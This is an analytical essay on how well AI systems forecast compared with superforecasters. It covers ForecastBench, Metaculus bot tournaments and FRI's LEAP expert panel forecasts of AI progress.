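*How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025 by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger of FRI, gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, where lower is better. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in about 15 months. Models would then match superforecasters in May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, or in January 2027 if counted from the date of the report. The researchers' own straight-line projection was November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They cautioned that the last part of the gap might be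 the hardest to close.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) also found that, on 464 Metaculus questions, the best models seemed to beat the crowd but were still significantly worse than superforecasters.

On market questions, some of the models' success came from the current market forecast, which the prompt includes in the version of the test that allows outside help. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated that forecast. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and 26 of 122 were identical. Bastani and colleagues therefore preferred the version without market forecasts as a measure of progress on these questions. In that version, the best models were improving by 0.036 a year.

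### The dispute over parity

FRI used LEAP, its recurring survey, to collect forecasts of when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, and published them in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little. One pointed out that FRI tests many systems every two weeks, so "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

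Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14 and 16 percent. As in the twelve-model study, failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality, but ForecastBench has far more questions, so a large gap is less likely to have gone undetected.

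Superforecasters and the best AI systems have stayed close in accuracy. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reported in October that superforecasters scored 68.9 on FRI's accuracy index and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Always answering 50 percent earns 50 on this index, and perfect foresight earns 100. The gap is equivalent to a Brier score difference of about 0.0006.

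Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and is building its own AI tools, rejected FRI's claim. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from July 2024. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quoted FRI confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters had not forecast any of the same questions. FRI had acknowledged that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

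Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024, with little chance to update their answers, while the AI companies could use any method they liked. Good Judgment Project experiments found that teams beat individuals, so the 2024 forecasts probably understate what superforecasters can do. FRI's result is for the median of superforecasters working separately, and a team might still be ahead of the AI systems.

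The complaint about copying is harder to assess. *Not So Fast* points out that FRI's July post doesn't address whether the leading systems still rely on market prices. A pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore match superforecasters on market questions largely by repeating human traders' estimates. It can't do that on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on FRI's preliminary leaderboard. Those results are the clearest evidence of independent AI skill, but they come from the questions where speed and access to data help most. Good Judgment cares least about these questions because its clients ask about new political situations with little data.

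The company's evidence is weak. It cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions and relied heavily on market prices. It also said superforecasters had been 100 percent sure of a cut in September 2025, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. Being right about one meeting proves little, especially when the market was nearly as sure. A better example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when markets shifted toward expecting no more rate rises and the superforecasters, correctly, barely changed their forecasts.

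Neither FRI's announcement nor Good Judgment's replies quote Tetlock, although both organizations grew out of his research. The ForecastBench paper, which Tetlock co-wrote, partly supports Good Judgment's position. It promised to survey superforecasters periodically, so that people and models would answer on the same date with the same information. The July 2026 comparison did not meet that standard.

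### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Each season, Metaculus has a team of its professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best AI "bots" on the same questions. The figures below, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, are the bots' average points per question against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bots' score | Significant lead for professionals? |
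|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer lead was tiny compared with how much scores varied from question to question (p = 0.935). In Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, the 95 percent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side but not with one as large as that of mid-2025. *Not So Fast* had cited wins by Metaculus's professionals in every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but that does not describe the 2026 results.

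Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten, which suggests that model quality matters more than the number of bots pooled.

The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season, provides noisier evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, on 20 August 2026. But overall ranks can mislead because many people answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a Claude-based bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

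De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because he came to think human judgment is often a shortcut for analysis that would take people too long. For one Cup question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. Hatch still expects people to do better where data are sparse and conditions are changing.

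### What a direct contest would settle

Metaculus's results resolve the complaint about different questions, but not all of Good Judgment's objections. Hatch says Metaculus's professional forecasters are not superforecasters, who work in teams and must answer at least 100 questions on Good Judgment's public site before the company will consider them. He has invited the leading AI companies to a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, and says none has accepted.

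Such a contest would remove the need to adjust for difficulty, along with any doubt about stale reference models or a two-year-old human score. It would also need fewer questions than a comparison between separate sets, because an unusually hard question would hurt both sides. Detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about 340 questions, as in the earlier example of 70 and 80 percent forecasts, but detecting one as small as the 0.0006 on FRI's index would take roughly 90,000. A contest of realistic size could therefore show whether either side has an advantage big enough to matter, but not which side is ahead when the gap is very small.

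The meaning of the result would depend on the rules. Letting superforecasters work in teams and revise their answers would test Good Judgment's claim about its method, whereas repeating FRI's 2024 round would not. Withholding market prices would show whether the AI systems can forecast without relying on human traders. If the human side may use AI, as de Neufville says top forecasters already do, the contest would measure whether people still add anything to what AI can do alone.

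## How fast AI is advancing and what the expert panel shows

Tetlock mainly complains that the debate over the pace of AI rarely produces forecasts anyone can score. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's recurring survey, is an attempt to fix that. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) introduced the survey in November 2025 as an answer to a public argument full of "bold claims and counterclaims". Tetlock and Arvind Narayanan are among the paper's 23 co-authors. Narayanan considers estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy but evidently sees some use in forecasts that can soon be checked.

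### Tetlock's case for precise forecasts

A month after the launch, Bloomberg Law's *There's a Better Way to Predict Where AI Is Headed* (2025) made the same case to a wider audience. It opens with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects AI to exceed human intelligence by 2030, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expects a change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. It contrasts them with skeptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and people who warn of an investment bubble, then continues, "We can do better than this." This version has no byline at the top, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* credits Tetlock with a recent Bloomberg essay on the aim of LEAP, so this essay is almost certainly his.

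Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes a June 2026 conference where Tetlock explained why prominent people avoid putting numbers on their forecasts. A phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance, so nobody can hold the speaker to it. Famous forecasters gain little by being more exact, since "the best they can do is tie" and a miss lowers their status.

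This fits some of the AI executives' statements better than others. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, a phrase nobody can score. He also put the probability that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100 percent. That forecast has a number and a date, but it still fails Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, because someone who could see 2030 would have to ask how to add up human intelligence.

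Tetlock gave no date or probability for human-level AI in his June remarks or in the opening of the essay, and the figures in LEAP's reports are the panel's. The preserved part of his X account ends years before LEAP's launch. He came closest to giving a timeline when he told the conference, speaking only of forecasting, that it was strange to work so hard on human judgment when "AI may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans". He did not put numbers on "soon" or "very close", though his own standard calls for them.

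### How LEAP works

The panel has 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and weights the public's answers to match the US population. The surveys began in June 2025, and FRI plans to run them roughly every month for three years. Panelists also explain their reasoning, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three rounds.

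For questions about quantities, FRI asks each panelist for a range of possible values, including a median, which the panelist thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below. The headline figure for a group is the median of its members' medians, which can hide a lot of disagreement. For example, the median expert expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 25 percent of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, but the most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50 percent and the most pessimistic quarter said 10 percent or less.

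The experts disagree widely, but their profession explains little of the disagreement. FRI compared the expert groups, such as economists and people in the AI industry, in pairs on each question. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20.

### Where superforecasters expect slower change

In the first three rounds, superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable on 69 percent of the forecasts related to the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26 percent and more on 4 percent. The table gives median forecasts from several rounds.

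| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US rideshare trips in self-driving cars, end of 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Worldwide capacity of very large data centers, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year AI reliably completes 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Superforecasters were usually less optimistic than the experts, and on self-driving cars their forecasts were lower than even the public's. Drug discovery was the only subject in the early rounds on which superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts.

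The question about software tasks comes from a later survey, in April and May 2026. Panelists in that survey also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for a second time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The scale had ten points, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by more than half.

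In the same survey, respondents predicted when most LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90 percent of the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming the agreement comes before 2100, which both groups thought 80 percent likely, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert holding exactly the median views would therefore put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and would reach even odds some years later.

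*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a paper Tetlock co-wrote, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to an economy, and less because they have different beliefs about when such systems will arrive. Much of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the experts agreed on how fast AI is advancing.

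### A forecast for 2030 that came true in weeks

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, FRI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 percent on one quarter's set of problems, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The question is about the best score achieved, so a harder set later cannot lower the answer.

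A commenter on FRI's report objected that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. When the panel made its forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The commenter thought that going from three problems to five was a real improvement, but smaller than the jump from one to five in the best single score suggested.

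Luck could account for some of the result. A model that solves 14 percent of such problems in the long run would get at least five out of 15 right about one time in twenty. The question uses the highest score among all the models tested, which makes a lucky result more likely.

Later results make luck a poor explanation. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score at the end of 2025 was 53 percent. On a set of 15 problems, that means eight correct, and a model with a 14 percent chance of solving each problem would do that well less than once in 2,000 attempts. The 53 percent score is also close to the 60 percent or more that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had expected for 2030.

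Outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's median half the time, so one miss like this doesn't show that the panel forecasts badly. The size of the miss does count against the panel, and more misses in the same direction would too.

### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

FRI gave LEAP panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. At LEAP's launch, FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. Of the launch results, this was the most directly relevant to the public's question about how fast AI is advancing, but also the least reliable.

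The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out on an online forum that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote and be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win.

A pseudonymous critic called titotal then worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. In titotal's example, a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to do so mistakenly if it doesn't. The expected vote for "rapid" is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. FRI planned to score the answers by squared error, which makes 36 the best answer for a panelist who believes 23. Many panelists probably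 gave the probability without doing this calculation, and one superforecaster who took part admitted doing so. The published 23 percent therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them now.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. The lowest option, slow progress, included AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of all that by 2030 at well below one in a thousand, and worried that calling it "slow" would push people's answers upward. An FRI researcher replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Later results have undercut the software part of the objection. By May 2026, the testing organization METR had measured an 80 percent success rate for Anthropic's Mythos model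 on tasks that take a human expert about three hours. But a scenario can still bias answers even if part of it later comes true. The FRI researcher said the institute had tried versions of the question with a section on current capabilities, but that longer surveys introduce other errors.

Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger of FRI discussed the problem with titotal, and FRI corrected both the white paper and its online announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended asking about the panel's future verdict, saying it gives FRI something to score in 2030, and argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. He seems right about the findings, because most LEAP questions concern plain quantities such as electricity use. Tetlock, a co-author, does not appear in the exchange.

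The episode is awkward for a project whose purpose is precision. FRI faced another complaint about how it condenses its results when Good Judgment objected that FRI's February 2026 blog post on ForecastBench forecasts had left out qualifications found in the full report. In spring 2026, FRI asked about AGI and again let the future panel decide the outcome, but this time it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

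### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of AI progress with various groups' predictions. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated that progress the most, that experts had done somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

He lists several misses besides the one on a coding test. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94 percent that September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In LEAP's early rounds, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help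 to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, after he had given that a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Todd's account of his own errors may also explain some of the superforecasters' errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or fall back to the older trend, so he often picked a number halfway between. That is usually sensible and close to what superforecasters do when they start from base rates. He also misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a model with a tiny score may be only a few doublings from a high one.

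His ranking of the groups is less well supported than his claim that progress was faster than expected. He judges company leaders leniently, counting them as nearly right if what they promised in six months took six to 18, but he makes no such allowance for LEAP's panelists. Superforecasters also did not always come last. In the spring 2026 survey, they expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, so all the groups were probably too low.

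"Almost everyone" is also too strong. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a separate survey on 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey tracked a worldview in which AI speeds up its own development. The survey probably attracted people who follow the field closely, so its results don't show that LEAP's panel was accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

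The best reason to take Todd seriously is that superforecasters had made the same error before. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated language models more than experts did. In 2025, they again predicted slower progress than occurred. But AI advanced rapidly in both periods, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress would look skilled. Todd's comparison can't distinguish those people from forecasters who would also notice a slowdown.

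With a panel that answers scored questions for years, FRI can, at least in principle, check whether the people who did best on the 2025 and 2026 questions stay ahead on later ones, including any where progress is slower than expected. It can also count how often results exceed a value that a panelist gave only a 10 percent chance of being exceeded. If that happens far more than a tenth of the time across unrelated subjects, the panel was overconfident and also underestimated the pace of progress.

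Some of LEAP's newer questions won't help with this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* concerns benefits that might follow from rapid progress. The most useful results will come from questions on which the groups differ and which measure something other than test scores. If self-driving cars provide close to 20 percent of US rideshare trips at the end of 2030, superforecasters will have underestimated the pace of change in the physical economy as well. A figure near 8 percent would suggest that they were too cautious about AI's abilities but right to be cautious about how quickly people adopt it. Superforecasters expect faster progress on eight-hour software tasks, so if AI can do them by 2028, Todd's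 ranking will have reversed on that question.
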